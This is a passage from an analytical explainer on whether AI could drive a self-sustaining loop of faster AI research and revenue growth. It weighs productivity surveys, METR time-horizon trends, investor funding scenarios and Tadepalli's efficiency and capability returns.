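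The second step assumes that extra work can always make up for a lack of experiments. If a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve, research effort can increase 2.5-fold only if the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is above about 0.57. If METR's estimate is right, either work and experiments substitute for each other fairly easily or AI also makes the experiments more productive.

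The quarter of research that Claude leads cannot explain a tenfold gain either. If the same researchers spend all their time on the other 74%, each task gets only 35% more of their time. Most of the gain would have to come from tasks that people and AI do together, the case Coey thinks Jones and Tonetti neglect.

Staff reports are weak evidence of how large the gain from AI is. In a survey by METR, technical workers put it at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 times in April 2026. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and wording of the company's staff survey and cited earlier research in which people struggled to judge such gains.

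Controlled studies would be more convincing, but the best-known one, by Joel Becker and colleagues in 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source programmers less productive. It tested tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current ones. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues said they still lacked data from a randomised trial of what better models add to research.

### Longer tasks

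METR also measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizons of public models have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours now, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

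The estimated growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

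The larger problem is that METR measures the horizon on tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with records of real work inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

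AI does better at smaller judgements. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions that arise during AI research. The best model won 64% of the comparisons in April 2026, while models from 2025 won half.

### Who pays for the chips?

AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. But investors still finance most of the companies' spending, so the link from output to machines depends partly on investors' expectations of what AI will earn, as well as on its current earnings.

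Anthropic has become profitable, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), so its earnings can pay for part of its growth. But it has also made enormous off-balance-sheet commitments to pay for infrastructure, and it depends on large customers whose spending could change quickly.

Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year and spends $20 billion, and its revenue triples every year. The table compares two rates of spending growth. At the slower rate, spending grows 2.5-fold a year, which is roughly enough to buy 3.3 times as much computing power each year if the price of computing power keeps halving every two and a half years.

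| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Spending if it triples | Needed from investors | Spending if it grows 2.5-fold | Needed from investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 180 | 90 | 125 | 35 |
| 3 | 270 | 540 | 270 | 313 | 43 |
| 4 | 810 | 1,620 | 810 | 781 | 0 |

Even in the slower case, the company needs more money from investors each year until its earnings catch up. If investors withdrew in year 2, it would have to cut spending by 28% in the slower case and by half in the faster one. A fall in its share price has a similar but milder effect, because the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. AI progress could then slow even though the technology worked as well as before. Spending funded by earnings is less exposed, since customers have no reason to give up a useful product when its maker's shares fall.

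Revenue also understates what AI is worth. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up chatbots, and estimated that users' benefit is substantially larger than the companies' revenue. But only the part of that benefit that users pay for gives companies money to buy chips. Local opposition can also stop companies from turning money into machines, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

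### Does AI raise output elsewhere?

National accounts count building a data centre as output, so AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP) before it does any useful work. The wider feedback loop works only if AI also makes the rest of the economy more productive.

Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies that their firms would use about 0.6% less labour.

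A gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under 0.5 percentage points a year. Total factor productivity in American business has grown 1.2% a year since 1950, so this would be a large addition. But productivity growth varies so much from year to year that economists would need several years of data to distinguish such a gain from chance, and longer to show that AI caused it.

AI also has to work reliably to be useful. Anthropic halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after accounting for how often Claude fails at real tasks, according to The Decoder. In late 2025, users collaborated with Claude in 52% of conversations on its website and handed over the whole task in 45%. A few months earlier, handing over the whole task had been more common.

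AI could also raise output by speeding up research in other fields. 金融界 reports that Anthropic's researchers used Claude to shorten the purification of a protein particle from about three days to 90 minutes. This is a large gain on one step, but a project also has slower steps.

### Testing for a self-sustaining loop

Progress at AI companies could be speeding up only because they keep adding staff and chips. In a self-sustaining loop, progress would keep speeding up even if the numbers of staff and chips stayed constant, but researchers cannot easily hold them constant to test this.

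Cunningham and colleagues instead test the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index. One point on the index is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A developer can gain a point by using about 15% more training compute or algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. If d is 1 for software research, algorithms that are 15% better also make the next improvement about 15% harder to find. Each one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%, or progress will slow.

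The paper estimates a gain of about 9% for each point Claude improves. In February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude then improved by 16 points, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Even this is probably too high, because the gain applies to people's work and not to experiments. If the two matter equally, research effort only doubled, which is about 4% per point.

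Newer models may have a larger effect. The gain that staff reported rose from fourfold in April to 12-fold by the autumn. If the models improved by six points over that period, each point made people's work 20% more productive but raised total research effort by only 10%. The two surveys are not really comparable, and the rise in research effort exceeds 15% per point only if experiments matter much less than people's work.

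### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. AI that becomes more efficient without learning new tasks leaves people as the weak link. AI that learns new tasks without becoming more efficient has to spread the same computing power over more work. Tadepalli therefore requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

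efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability returns = decline of the share of tasks that need people / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Tadepalli measures growth in logarithms, so that a doubling always counts the same.

For the first ratio, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. For the second, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days, with better software causing about 46% of that growth. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. With σ at 0.61, the second ratio is 3.45.

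| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a self-sustaining loop, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs. The model also leaves out experiments and training compute.

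METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months would raise capability returns to about 4.1, but this makes little difference to the overall result because efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. With Tadepalli's other numbers unchanged, capability returns would fall below 1 only if the horizon took more than about 15 months to double. Capability could become the bottleneck if the horizon for real work grows much more slowly than METR's, as Naam argues.

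The efficiency result depends heavily on how fast research effort grows. If effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, efficiency returns fall to 0.84. AI's own work may have made effort grow faster still. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that its models use for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. But the highest estimate of efficiency growth is tenfold a year, which would give returns of 2.1 even if effort tripled. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of Tadepalli's uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

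### Adding the money

These tests hold computing power constant, but better models also bring in revenue that pays for more of it. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that adds this loop to the research loop, though they leave estimating it to future work. The figures they collect allow a rough estimate.

If one point on the index takes 15% more training compute, the revenue loop can sustain itself only if each point raises revenue by at least 15%. Claude gained 16 points in at most 19 months, or at least 10 points a year, so revenue that triples each year rises by no more than about 12% per point. The table divides the logarithm of each gain by the logarithm of the required 15% gain. The two loops together are self-sustaining if their ratios add up to more than 1.

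| Assumptions | Research loop | Revenue loop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fourfold gain applies to all research, and better models cause all revenue growth | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| The gain applies only to people's work, which is half of research | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Better models also cause only half of revenue growth | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

The loops could sustain each other even though neither is strong enough alone. The last row may be the most realistic, because some revenue comes from customers who are only now adopting models that already existed. But the calculation leaves out the extra experiments that revenue can pay for, and including them would raise every sum. It also uses revenue growth for the whole industry, and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster.

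The revenue loop is slower than the research loop because companies have to build data centres before they can use more chips. The revenue loop could stay as strong as it is now only if the rest of the economy eventually grew much faster than the 0.8% over three years that executives expect from AI.
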